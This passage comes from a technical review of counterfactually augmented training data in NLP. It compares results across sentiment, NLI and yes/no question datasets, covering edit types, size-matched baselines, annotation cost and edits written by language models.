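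Training on edits alone produces the same failure in reverse. The SVM then scores 91.2% on edited reviews and 58.3% on originals, because words that the edits left unchanged now go with the opposite label. For example, "horror" now tends to appear in positive reviews. These shortcuts cancel only when the training data also includes the original reviews.

The edited reviews also seem easier to classify. When trained on 1,707 reviews of the same kind as the test set, the SVM reaches 91.2% accuracy on edited reviews and 80.0% on originals. Naive Bayes, the Bi-LSTM and BERT show the same pattern (ELMo doesn't), and all five CAD models score higher on edited reviews than on originals, by 3.6 to 10.5 points. One likely reason is that editors draw on a small stock of words. When they made a negative review positive, they most often inserted words such as "great", "good", "best" and "amazing", and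 removed words such as "bad", "worst" and "waste". A classifier that learned this short list would do very well on edited reviews and less well on reviews that express an opinion in other ways. Editors working towards a target label may also have made the sentiment plainer.

Kaushik and colleagues' data split doesn't help separate these explanations. They divided the reviews into training, validation and test sets only after the editing, and they don't report keeping each worker's edits in a single set. Across both tasks, 518 people wrote the edits in the final datasets. Splitting the reviews by editor would at least have shown whether individual editors' habits mattered.

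The theory explains the last row of the table less well. Edits make up about 8% of that training set, so by the formula for unequal numbers of seeds and edits, the unedited words keep about 84% of their correlation with the label. Naive Bayes improves only from 42.8% to 48.4%, about as expected. The other models gain 6 to 20 points on edited reviews, which such weak cancellation probably can't explain alone. They may have learned the editors' vocabulary, or learned to treat edited-looking reviews differently. The second possibility worried Kaushik and colleagues enough that they tested how well models could tell the two kinds of review apart. Or 1,707 sharp contrasts may be enough for a flexible model to learn something real about sentiment.

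BERT's 9-point gain on edited reviews doesn't guarantee that it got both versions of more reviews right. Kaushik and colleagues don't report contrast consistency, the share of pairs in which both versions are classified correctly, but their accuracies limit what it can be. For BERT, it must lie between 76.3% and 86.1% with 3,400 originals and between 83.6% and 88.5% with CAD. These ranges overlap, so it may not have risen. For the SVM, the ranges are 39.4% to 54.3% and 71.0% to 83.7%, so it certainly rose.

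### Edited premises and edited hypotheses

For NLI, Kaushik and colleagues tested BERT separately on pairs with an edited premise and pairs with an edited hypothesis.

| Training pairs | Original SNLI pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,666 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,332 premise edits | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,332 hypothesis edits | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| All 6,664 edits | 64.7 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
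| Originals and all edits (CAD) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| About 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| About 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Nearly all of the gain is on edited premises, where CAD beats the size-matched baseline by 20 points. On edited hypotheses it is ahead by 3.5 points, or 28 of the 800 test pairs, which could partly be noise. On ordinary SNLI pairs it is 4.3 points behind. Training on the full SNLI set, which has 60 times as much data and no edits, gives better results than CAD on edited hypotheses but scores 10 points lower than CAD on edited premises.

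Results from classifiers given only the hypothesis help explain the difference. After training on 500,000 ordinary pairs, such a classifier scores 15.4% on edited premises, where always giving the most common label would score 34.6%. It scores so low because the edit changes the label but not the hypothesis, so a cue in the hypothesis that gave the right answer for the seed must give the wrong one for the edit. CAD removes much of this shortcut, and a test of edited premises is very sensitive to its removal.

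On edited hypotheses, the same classifier scores 53.2%, far above the 34.6% baseline. The workers who rewrote the hypotheses evidently had many of the same writing habits as the people who wrote SNLI, so a model can still do fairly well on their edits without the premise. The hypothesis edits are therefore a weaker test of reasoning than they appear.

The second and third rows give an early hint that BERT does worse when the training and test sets contain different kinds of edit. Trained on hypothesis edits, it scores 67.0% on hypothesis edits and 47.4% on premise edits. Trained on premise edits, it scores 66.3% on premise edits and 50.1% on hypothesis edits, which is lower than its score after training on half as many ordinary pairs. The comparison isn't clean, however, because neither training set includes the seeds. Every hypothesis in the premise edits appears only with the two labels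 it did not originally have, so BERT can learn a reversed version of the old shortcut.

### Expert edits of the same reviews

A test set edited by different people would be a better test, and Gardner and colleagues' contrast set provides one for IMDb. It uses the same 488 test reviews, so the films, the source and the original wording stay constant and only the editors change. None of these reviews is in the CAD training set, so reusing them causes no leakage between training and test data.

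The expert edits are apparently harder than the crowd's. BERT trained on original reviews loses 9.6 points on the expert edits. In Kaushik and colleagues' table, BERT trained on 19,000 original reviews scores about the same on the unedited reviews but loses only 4.9 points on the crowd's edits. The two figures come from separate training runs, but a gap this large between edits of the same reviews suggests that the score depends a good deal on who did the editing.

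Gardner and colleagues report only this one BERT model for IMDb. They don't test a model trained on the crowd edits, so their results can't show how much of CAD's gain remains when different people edit the test set. That model's score on their test set would be more informative than any score in the CAD table.

### Edits written by language models

In more recent work, a language model usually writes the training edits. This lowers the cost and can also mean that the training and test edits come from different editors.

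*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) presents a method called iFlip. A language model edits a text towards a target label, and a trained classifier labels the result. If the classifier doesn't give the target label, the language model tries again with feedback, for up to five rounds. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, the words that most influenced its prediction, or the language model's own written criticism. The researchers trained classifiers on the originals plus edits by OLMo2-7B, a small open model, and tested them on edits written by people.

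Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied edits in six languages in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, using XNLI (a translated NLI dataset) and SIB200 (sentences labelled with one of seven topics). For the XNLI test, they reused the SNLI edits written by Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers. For SIB200, they had their own annotators write the test edits in English. They then used Llama3.3-70B to translate both sets into the other languages.

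In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) built the training and test sets with the same automated pipeline. It finds two-word phrases in SNLI hypotheses that give away the label, such as "nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times with "contradiction" and never with another label. Then gpt-5-mini rewrites the premise to change the label, keeping the hypothesis the same. For example, adding "inside" to a premise about two boys on a trampoline makes it contradict the hypothesis "The boys are outside". Two language models, including gpt-5-mini, check each edit, and the pipeline discards it unless they agree.

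The table gives accuracy before and after adding the edits to the training data, except in the last row, where the score on edits is contrast consistency. The ranges cover the six kinds of iFlip feedback tested. The XNLI and SIB200 rows are for English.

| Data | Training edits by | Test edits by | Score on edits | Score on ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, iFlip | OLMo2-7B | People | 50.1 → 71.1–90.9 | 77.9 → 87.9–93.1 |
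| SNLI premises, iFlip | OLMo2-7B | People | 33.4 → 27.0–33.0 | 40.9 → 37.4–40.4 |
| SNLI hypotheses, iFlip | OLMo2-7B | People | 33.9 → 33.8–36.9 | 40.9 → 37.5–44.1 |
| SIB200 | Qwen2.5-7B | In-house annotators | 68 → 82 | 83.8 → 82.8 |
| XNLI | Qwen2.5-7B | Crowd workers | 38 → 26 | 68.7 → 69.9 |
| SNLI giveaway phrases | gpt-5-mini | gpt-5-mini | 63.5 → 81.0 | 89.4 → 88.4 |

The IMDb result is the best evidence here that a gain can persist when the training and test edits come from different sources. Training on human-written edits brings the classifier to 91.3% on the human test edits, and training on the best iFlip edits brings it to 90.9%. So, at least for sentiment, a model can do well on human edits without training on them. But the unaugmented classifier's score is suspiciously low. It is at chance, whereas Kaushik and colleagues' BERT scored 82.2% on edited reviews after training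 on only 1,707 originals. Adding the edits also doubles the training data, and accuracy on ordinary reviews rises by at least 10 points, so some of the improvement probably comes from having more training examples.

Between 96% and 98% of OLMo2-7B's IMDb edits changed the classifier's answer, whichever kind of feedback the model received. But training on edits made with a list of influential words led to about 90% accuracy on the human test, compared with 71% or 72% for edits made with confidence scores or written criticism. Whether an edit flips a classifier's answer is therefore a poor guide to how useful it will be for training.

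In NLI, every version of iFlip's premise edits left the classifier below its starting score on human premise edits, although human-written training edits raised that score to 50.9%. iFlip accepts an edit as soon as the classifier changes its answer, even if a person would keep the original label, so some training labels may be wrong. Scores below one third, the level expected from guessing, suggest that the classifier learned something misleading. It may have come to rely more on the hypothesis, which leads to a wrong answer when an edit to the premise changes the label.

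The multilingual results split in the same way, with a gain on topics and a loss on NLI. The score on ordinary examples fell slightly for topics and rose slightly for NLI. I would not read much into the size of these changes.

The baseline scores on the edited tests are even whole numbers in all six languages, as they would be with 50 test examples. If there were 50, the English gain on SIB200 is seven examples and the loss on XNLI is six. When training covered all six languages, both changes shrank to a single example. The XNLI test also differs from the training data in its source text as well as its editor, because XNLI descends from MultiNLI and the test edits come from SNLI's image captions. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues blame flawed training edits, and note that many SIB200 edits change a classifier's answer without changing the true topic.

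Román Jaimes reports a large gain in consistency and a one-point loss in ordinary accuracy, but the training and test sets share an editor, a prompt, judges and a method of choosing phrases. The pipeline also never edits a premise to make the label "neutral". It changes entailments to contradictions and contradictions to entailments, and splits neutral seeds between those two labels. A classifier that could recognise premises edited by gpt-5-mini could therefore rule out "neutral" in both training and testing.

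### Learning the task or learning the edits

Gardner and colleagues kept contrast sets out of training to avoid this kind of ambiguity. A contrast set contains only some of the possible small changes to a test example, so they treat a model's score on it as an upper bound on how well the model's decisions match the correct ones near that example. Training on the same kind of edits gives the model practice on the changes being tested. Its score can then rise a lot while its answers to other small changes stay just as bad, which makes the bound less informative.

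The mix of edits in a test set affects scores even when a model hasn't been trained on counterfactually augmented data. On DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, Gardner and colleagues' model scored 67.5 (on a scale of 0 to 100) when the edit added a reasoning step and 47.3 when it reordered events. Training on many edits that add a step could therefore raise the average score without improving results on reordered events.

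Still, if two nearly identical texts have different correct labels, a competent model should label both correctly, no matter who wrote the second one. Gardner and colleagues tested a grammatical parser on such pairs. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks", while in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of pairs, which is a failure even though a researcher made up the second sentence. By the same reasoning, Román Jaimes's classifier improved in one definite respect. The two members of each pair share a hypothesis but have different labels, so a model that gets both right must be using the premise.

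This reply justifies using the test, but not inferring from a higher score that a model grasps the task better. A model can use the premise and still look only for the sorts of words that gpt-5-mini tends to change. Failure on an edited pair is informative whoever wrote the pair, but success is informative only to the extent that the model couldn't have learned the editor's habits beforehand.

Telling the two readings apart requires comparing a CAD model with a size-matched baseline on two edited versions of the same test seeds. One version should use the training editors and their usual kinds of edit, and the other should use different editors and different kinds of edit. If CAD's advantage is about the same on both, the model has learned something general, but if the advantage shrinks or reverses on the second, the model has mostly learned the edits. The IMDb reviews already have versions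 edited by crowd workers and by experts, but the kinds of edit overlap because the experts also worked largely by replacing evaluative words, changing "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy". A stricter test has to vary the kind of edit as well.

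## Experiments that train on one kind of edit and test on another

Joshi and He varied the type of edit while keeping the source data and the editors the same. They took the pairs that Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers wrote for SNLI, sorted them by the form of the edit, trained a classifier on one type and tested it on all types.

### Six types of edit

Joshi and He used grammatical rules to divide the edits into six types. The counts below include both seeds and edits.

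| Edit type | What changes | Example | Examples available | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A few words, each replaced by the same part of speech | "The boy is swimming" → "The boy is running" | 1,568 | 406 |
| Insert | Words or short phrases added, nothing else | "The man is digging" → "The tall man is digging" | 1,462 | 376 |
| Resemantic | A short phrase replaced, sentence structure kept | "The actor saw the director" → "The actor had just met the director" | 2,760 | 640 |
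| Delete | Words or short phrases removed, nothing else | "The lazy person just woke up" → "The person just woke up" | 562 | 250 |
| Quantifier | A number or quantity word | "many children" → "three children" | 344 | 206 |
| Negation | A negating word | "not" added to "A dog is fetching" | 200 | 80 |

Some edits fit more than one type. Adding "not" is both a negation and an insertion, and changing "many" to "three" both changes a quantifier and replaces one word with another. Joshi and He ranked the types and assigned each ambiguous edit to the higher-ranked one, so the insertion set excludes insertions of "not", which count as negation.

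Only the first three types had enough examples for training. Each training set had 700 seeds and their 700 edits, and the size-matched baseline had 1,400 unedited SNLI examples. Joshi and He trained RoBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT, five times on each set from different random starting points. They chose the version of each model that did best on held-out examples of its own training type, which may slightly favour the aligned tests.

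### Results on natural language inference

Each cell gives the average accuracy over the five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Training data | Lexical | Insert | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited SNLI | 75.2 (0.3) | 74.9 (1.1) | 76.8 (0.7) | 74.4 (0.2) | 69.3 (2.1) | 65.8 (2.3) |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 (2.1) | 68.6 (5.3) | 71.5 (3.1) | 69.9 (3.8) | 66.0 (3.0) | 61.8 (5.3) |
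| Insertions | 67.8 (4.0) | 79.3 (0.4) | 70.5 (2.2) | 66.3 (3.1) | 55.0 (4.1) | 69.8 (2.4) |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1 (2.1) | 76.4 (1.1) | 75.3 (1.1) | 71.3 (0.4) | 66.8 (1.7) | 70.2 (1.1) |

In the row for insertions, the model scores 79.3% on other insertions, compared with 74.9% for the baseline. It scores below the baseline on lexical edits (67.8% against 75.2%) and negation (55.0% against 69.3%). Anyone who tested this model only on insertions would report a gain of more than 4 points and miss losses of about 7 and 14 points.

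*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022), a set of lecture slides, gives a toy example that may help explain why insertions do so much damage. A simple word-weighting classifier is trained on "The book is good", labelled positive, and "The movie is boring", labelled negative, so it gives "good" a weight of +1 and "boring" a weight of −1. One edit of each sentence is then added to the training data: "The book is not good" and "The movie is fascinating". The weight of "good" drops to zero because the word now appears once with each label. The weight of "boring" only shrinks to −0.5 because the edit removed the word. An insertion leaves every original word in place, so the classifier learns to discount all of them.

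RoBERTa trained on insertions still uses many words that insertions never change. A model that always gave both members of a pair the same answer could score at most 50%, and the insertion model scores well above that on lexical, resemantic and quantifier edits. On negation it scores close to 50%. One possible reason is that adding a detail such as "tall" often turns an entailed hypothesis into a neutral one, whereas adding "not" often produces a contradiction. A model that had learned to answer "neutral" whenever it saw an extra word would get many negations wrong.

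The model trained on insertions improves by 4 points on deletions. This is not very surprising, because a deletion pair is an insertion pair with the seed and edit swapped. The test includes both members of each pair, so both kinds of pair present much the same contrast.

Resemantic edits are another exception. Training on them raises accuracy on lexical edits, insertions and deletions, but slightly lowers it on resemantic edits themselves. Joshi and He think training on them helps with other types because the category is broad, since replacing any phrase includes much of what the narrower types do. That could explain those gains, but not why accuracy on resemantic edits doesn't improve.

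The largest loss in the table, 14 points on the negation test, is also the least precisely measured. The test has only 80 examples, so the drop corresponds to about 11 examples. Averaging over five runs doesn't help much, because every run uses the same 80.

### Different samples and more data

The standard deviations in the table also don't include variation from the choice of training examples. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples, the baseline trained on unedited data did worse, averaging 69.1% on quantifier edits instead of 74.4%, and 71.4% on insertions instead of 74.9%.

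They also ran a larger version with 7,000 training examples, 10% of which were edits of a single type. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost compared with a model trained on the same amount of unedited data.

| Training edits | Setting | Lexical | Insert | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 1,400 examples, five samples | +6.8 | +2.7 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +3.4 |
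| Lexical | 7,000 examples, 10% edits | +3.6 | −0.8 | +1.0 | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Insert | 1,400 examples, five samples | −4.0 | +7.6 | −2.1 | −1.0 | −9.0 | +5.2 |
| Insert | 7,000 examples, 10% edits | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.7 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| Resemantic | 1,400 examples, five samples | +2.2 | +5.2 | +1.6 | +1.7 | +0.5 | +6.8 |
| Resemantic | 7,000 examples, 10% edits | +1.3 | −0.1 | +1.2 | +0.7 | −1.5 | +3.0 |

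With the new samples, training on lexical edits no longer hurts on any test, whereas in the first table it lost 3 to 6 points on all five unaligned tests. Joshi and He write that most of their trends hold. The larger gains on aligned tests do hold for lexical edits and insertions, but of the three training types, only insertions still do worse than unedited data. Even that result comes from one collection of only 1,462 insertion examples. Any two samples of 1,400 from it are nearly identical, so resampling can't show what a different set of insertions would do.

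In the larger experiment, most of the losses and most of the gain from insertions disappear. This fits the linear model, in which a small share of edits has little effect. More of the gain from lexical edits remains, at 3.6 points when the model is tested on lexical edits.

### Results on yes/no questions

Joshi and He ran the same kind of experiment on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages. Models trained only on edited pairs did no better than guessing, so Joshi and He used the full training set of 9,427 examples and replaced 683 of them with CAD of one edit type. There were too few deletion edits to test that type.

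| Training data | Lexical | Resemantic | Negation | Quantifier | Insert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited BoolQ | 65.8 | 69.0 | 62.6 | 61.0 | 57.1 |
| Lexical edits | 77.4 | 80.8 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 66.8 |
| Resemantic edits | 72.3 | 75.6 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.9 |
| Negation edits | 63.2 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 61.8 | 65.4 |

Gains transfer much further here. Training on lexical edits improves results on every test, and it helps more on resemantic edits than training on resemantic edits does. Replacing a word and replacing a phrase are similar enough that a model may not distinguish much between them. Training on negation edits fits the theory better, since it raises results by 10 points on negation edits, lowers them by 2 to 3 points on lexical and resemantic edits, and barely changes them on quantifier edits.

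All three kinds of training improve accuracy on insertions by 8 to 10 points, although none of the models trained on insertions. The models may have learned something common to all CAD, such as that a small change in wording can reverse the answer. The losses may be smaller than in the first NLI experiment because CAD makes up only about 7% of the training data, which leaves many ordinary examples in which unedited features remain useful. However, the tests are small, with 118 examples for insertions and 80 for quantifiers.

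### Challenge sets as training data

Two studies from 2019 addressed a similar question about challenge sets. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) further trained two MultiNLI-trained networks on up to 1,000 examples from one of Naik and colleagues' stress tests. They then tested each network on new examples from the same stress test and on ordinary MultiNLI. If the further training fixes the problem without lowering accuracy on MultiNLI, they blame a gap in the original training data. If it doesn't help, they blame the model. If accuracy on MultiNLI falls, the challenge set probably conflicts with the original data.

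All three outcomes occurred. One network, ESIM, closed more than 90% of the gap between its stress-test and ordinary accuracy on the word-overlap and negation tests with only 100 examples. Neither network improved much on the spelling-error or length tests. Both closed the whole gap on numerical reasoning, but their ordinary accuracy fell substantially.

Liu and colleagues doubted that a network could learn arithmetic from so few examples, and found that three rules correctly label about 82% of the numerical test:

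- If the hypothesis contains "more than" or "less than", answer "neutral".
- If only the premise contains one of these phrases, answer "entailment".
- If neither sentence does, answer "contradiction".

The networks could therefore have scored high without comparing any numbers. Each was tested only on MultiNLI and the challenge set it had trained on, so the experiment has an aligned test but no unaligned one.

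In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) used a BERT model trained on MultiNLI and generated new examples from templates, which let them change one property and hold the others fixed. One set of examples covered dative alternation, as in "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". The other covered numbers. For example, if the premise says a marriage lasted "more than 7 years", it entails the hypothesis that the marriage lasted "more than 2 years" and contradicts the hypothesis that it lasted "less than 5 years". Each premise appears with several nearly identical hypotheses that have different labels, so the data resemble CAD, although they were not made by editing labelled examples.

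When training and test examples came from the same mixture, BERT seemed to learn both skills. Its accuracy on contradictions in the dative set rose from about zero to 90% after 4,000 examples, and it did well on numbers after about 10,000. By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, MultiNLI simply contained too few such examples. Rozen and colleagues then varied the training and test sets separately:

- For datives, BERT coped about equally well with verbs it had not seen in the dative training examples. But training on short, simple sentences worked less well for long, complex ones than training on complex sentences did.
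- For numbers, sentence complexity made little difference once BERT had seen enough examples. But when it trained on numbers from 30 to 49 and the test used 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have stopped rising.

Rozen and colleagues suspect that BERT mostly memorised pairs of numbers. The range from 30 to 49 allows only 400 ordered pairs, so with 20,000 examples BERT could see each pair about 50 times. The training and test sets shared their templates, so the failure must come from the numbers. Joshi and He's edit categories describe the form of a change, so a model could likewise do well on quantifier edits while knowing only the quantities that editors tend to use.

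In *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) ran a fuller crossed experiment on a form of NLI in which the premise is a table of facts. They took a large RoBERTa model trained for this task, trained it further on 500 altered hypotheses of one kind, and tested it on 1,000 of each of five kinds. Two of the kinds, character errors and paraphrases, normally keep the label, while the other three are closer to counterfactual edits.

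| Further training on | Negation | Numbers | Locations | Paraphrases | Original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 | 67.1 | 72.7 |
| Negation | 71.9 | 69.6 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 66.9 |
| Numbers | 49.6 | 85.4 | 83.0 | 57.6 | 62.1 |
| Locations | 53.9 | 84.6 | 86.1 | 53.5 | 55.8 |

Training on either number or location edits helps almost as much with the other kind as with the same kind. Both kinds of edit replace one fact with another that doesn't match the table, so the model may have become better at checking facts against the table. But its accuracy on the original test drops by 11 points after training on numbers and 17 after training on locations. A model that had only become more likely to answer "contradiction" could show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues warned that a challenge set dominated by one label has this effect. The comparison also lacks a size-matched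 baseline, because the model in the first row received no further training.

### Training on several types at once

Real CAD mixes many types of edit, and the linear model predicts that a varied mixture avoids much of the damage. Joshi and He tested this on MultiNLI, whose examples are not edits of SNLI. They trained on insertions alone, then added lexical edits, then resemantic edits, then the remaining types, keeping the total at 1,400 examples. Accuracy rose as they added types, and with all of them it exceeded the accuracy from training on unedited SNLI data.

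Because the total stayed fixed, the rise can't come from extra data. But He's slides show the types added in only one order, starting with insertions, which transferred worst in the NLI experiment. Each new type also replaced some insertions, so accuracy might have risen because the added edits were better rather than because the mixture was more varied. Training on lexical or resemantic edits alone and testing on MultiNLI would help separate the two explanations, as would adding the types in several orders.

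Qiu and colleagues report a similar rise with a different kind of variety. They trained T5, another pretrained model, on SNLI seeds with one to four edits each. The edits differed in their target label and in whether they changed the premise or the hypothesis. Average accuracy on MultiNLI and three stress tests rose from 58.6% with one edit per seed to 64.5% with four. Training on 20,000 unedited examples gave 61.2%.

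The extra edits also increased the training set from about 3,300 to 8,300 examples, and accuracy on ordinary SNLI rose from 74.5% to 80.1%, nearly as much as on the unfamiliar tests. More variety should help mainly on unfamiliar tests, whereas more data should help on both. The similar gains suggest that much of the improvement came from the extra data, so this result is weaker evidence for diversity than Joshi and He's fixed-size experiment.

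## Comparisons at equal data size and cost, and across pretrained models

Adding edits to a training set makes it larger, and more data usually helps whatever the new examples are. Qiu and colleagues' result has this problem, as does any comparison between CAD and its own seeds. A size-matched baseline removes it. If CAD still does better, an edit helps more than another ordinary example. Anyone paying for the data would also want to know how many ordinary examples the same money would buy.

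### Equal amounts of NLI data

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on three kinds of data:

- Kaushik and colleagues' NLI training set, which has about 8,300 seeds and edits
- five random samples of 8,300 unedited SNLI examples
- the 1,700 seeds alone

They trained on each training set 20 times with randomly chosen settings, then tested the models on MultiNLI's 20,000 validation pairs. The premises in those pairs come from ten sources of text, while SNLI's are all image captions.

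CAD had a higher median accuracy than the seeds, but no higher than the unedited samples. The edits therefore helped, but the same number of ordinary SNLI examples helped just as much. Chance is unlikely to explain the strong baseline, because there were five unedited samples. Results were similar on most of the challenge sets.

Huang and colleagues also counted the distinct four-word sequences (4-grams) in each training set. The unedited sample had 60,200, CAD had 42,500 and the seeds had 21,500. The 6,664 edits thus added only about three new 4-grams each on average, because most of an edited sentence repeats its seed. Huang and colleagues suggest that the edits may have improved on the seeds simply by adding more varied wording.

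The counts can't establish this, since almost any additional text would raise them. CAD also did about as well as the unedited data despite having about 30% fewer 4-grams, whereas it should have done worse if varied wording were all that mattered. The contrast between seed and edit may have helped roughly enough to offset the narrower range of text. Comparing CAD with an unedited sample cut down to the same number of 4-grams would help settle this.

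The result also depends on the amount of data. Joshi and He trained models on increasing amounts of CAD and on equal amounts of unedited SNLI data, again testing on MultiNLI. CAD did better up to about 2,000 examples, after which the unedited data did better. This may be why CAD with all edit types beat unedited data in Joshi and He's 1,400-example experiment but gave no advantage with Huang and colleagues' 8,300 examples.

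Joshi and He think the curve for CAD flattens because new edits tend to repeat the same kinds of change, whereas new ordinary examples keep adding new robust features. But the flattening could also come from a lack of new scenes. With four edits per seed, 8,300 examples of CAD describe at most 1,666 different scenes, probably far fewer than the unedited sample. Using one edit per seed and more seeds would show which explanation is right.

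In Qiu and colleagues' T5 experiment, by contrast, CAD did better than a larger unedited set. But their average includes stress tests as well as MultiNLI, so it doesn't directly contradict these results.

### What an edit costs

Comparing equal numbers of examples is less fair if edits cost less than new examples. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, tested this with the yes/no questions of BoolQ. They gave crowd workers a question, its passage and the correct answer, and asked them to reverse the answer by adding or removing at most four words. For example, "Will there be a season 4 of da vinci's demons?" (no) became "Was there a season 3 of da vinci's demons?" (yes). Workers had to keep producing edits until a RoBERTa model was unsure of the answer. Other workers then checked the questions. The final set had about 17,000 questions based on 4,000 seed questions.

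Let *r* be the price of an edit divided by the price of a new question. A group consisting of one seed and *c* − 1 edits costs 1 + (*c* − 1)*r*, measured in new questions. A budget of *b* therefore buys *C* groups, where

*b* = (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*) × *C*

Suppose a new question costs $0.60 and the budget is $900, enough for 1,500 new questions. The buyer could instead get groups of four, each with one seed and three edits:

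- If an edit costs $0.20, then *r* = 1/3 and a group costs $1.20. The budget buys 750 groups, or 3,000 questions.
- If an edit also costs $0.60, then *r* = 1 and a group costs $2.40. The budget buys 375 groups, or 1,500 questions.

At the lower price, the dataset has half as many seeds but twice as many questions in total. At the higher price, it has a quarter as many seeds and the same total number of questions.

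Khashabi and colleagues paid about $0.20 per question for their edited dataset. They didn't know what BoolQ had cost, so the $0.60 is their guess at the usual price of a new question. With a budget of 1,500 and *r* = 1/3, they estimate that groups of four are about 10% more effective than single questions on Gardner and colleagues' expert-written contrast set for BoolQ, and about 5% more effective on yes/no questions from MultiRC, another reading-comprehension dataset. They conclude that edits are worth buying when *r* is 0.6 or less.

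These gains seem to come largely from the extra questions. When Khashabi and colleagues fixed the total at 3,700 questions (*r* = 1), group size made no difference on two of the three tests. So CAD can be worth its cost even if an edited question improves the model no more than a new one does.

They also trained RoBERTa on the full datasets, which are nearly equal in size. BoolQ has about 9,400 unedited training questions, and the edited dataset has about 9,700, including its seeds. The table gives accuracy in percent.

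| Training questions | Original BoolQ | Crowd-edited BoolQ | Expert contrast set | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.1 | 68.7 | 71.1 | 70.3 |
| Seeds and edits | 78.6 | 78.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 |
| Both datasets | 85.5 | 81.1 | 76.4 | 78.8 |

At the data size in the first two rows, CAD is 9.7 points ahead on questions edited by the same kind of crowd worker, but it loses that advantage on questions edited by experts, where it is 1.8 points behind. The expert set has only 339 questions, so 1.8 points is about six questions and doesn't show that CAD is worse. Combining the datasets improves results on both edited tests and on MultiRC, but it also adds roughly 7,300 questions.

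The MultiRC result favours CAD by 6.2 points, or 16 of the 260 questions. But Joshi and He, who used the same edited dataset and also tested on MultiRC, found that CAD did about as well as unedited data at 1,000 examples and got worse as they added more. They scored the models by F1, which balances missed answers against false ones, while Khashabi and colleagues used accuracy. It isn't clear whether the different metrics explain the disagreement.

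### Is editing really cheaper?

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) measured annotation time directly in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*. Their annotators wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one per label. In the ordinary version, they started with empty text boxes. In two others, they were given text to edit, either a copy of the premise or a similar sentence from Wikipedia. Every version took three to four minutes per premise, so editing saved no noticeable time.

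If the same is true of CAD, *r* is close to 1 for NLI and edits have no price advantage. Huang and colleagues assume this when they conclude that crowdsourced edits have "no obvious value" as training data under current methods. The assumption is only approximate, because Bowman and colleagues' annotators were turning a sentence into a hypothesis, not changing the label of an existing example.

The ratio probably varies a lot between tasks. An NLI hypothesis is one short sentence, so editing one instead of writing a new one saves little work. Editing a long film review takes much less work than writing one, but viewers already write and rate reviews for free, so an edited review can cost far more than an unedited one. Khashabi and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation assumes workers write each new question, which isn't always how researchers build datasets.

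Bowman and colleagues collected 8,500 examples with each method, so their results compare editing with free writing at equal data size. A RoBERTa model that saw only the hypotheses scored 57.9% on the freely written data and 40.4% on the data made by editing premises, so editing had removed much of the shortcut of predicting labels from the hypothesis alone. But when they used each dataset as preliminary training for eight other language tasks, the freely written data gave an average score of 72.2 and the edited premises 69.6. Data written by starting from a similar sentence gave 70.3, and skipping NLI training gave 67.3.

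Their results also suggest that MultiNLI is not a neutral test of CAD. They trained a hypothesis-only model on their freely written data, which uses premises from Wikipedia, and tested it on MultiNLI. It scored 52.2%, compared with about a third for guessing. Training on edited premises reduced this to 39.4%. Writers' habits evidently carry over between datasets when the writers follow similar instructions.

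Annotators wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI from much the same instructions, so a model trained on unedited SNLI can probably gain some accuracy on MultiNLI from shortcuts that CAD would weaken. In Joshi and He's linear model, CAD can't beat unedited data when the spurious features keep their relation to the label in the test data. CAD might therefore somewhat improve how a model handles the task even if it only ties with unedited data on MultiNLI.

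### When a language model writes the edits

Language models have made edits much cheaper. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) prompted models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 to edit reviews, news articles and SNLI pairs, with no sample edits or extra training. In one version, the language model first lists the words that led a classifier to its answer, then changes as few of them as possible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the edits to test and explain classifiers, not to train them.

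If edits were free, the $900 budget would still buy all 1,500 seeds, plus three edits for each, or 6,000 questions in total. CAD would then only have to beat training on the seeds alone, which it usually does. But a language model can also write entirely new examples at little cost. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, had models generate new premises and hypotheses in a range of domains. The relevant price ratio is then that of a machine-written edit to a machine-written new example, and it could again be close to 1.

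Checking the edits may also cost money. Khashabi and colleagues had several people answer each edited question and discarded any question on which the answers differed. Skipping this step saves money but can leave wrong labels in the training data. Wang and colleagues blamed flawed machine-written edits for the loss of accuracy on their English XNLI test, so even free edits can make a model less accurate.

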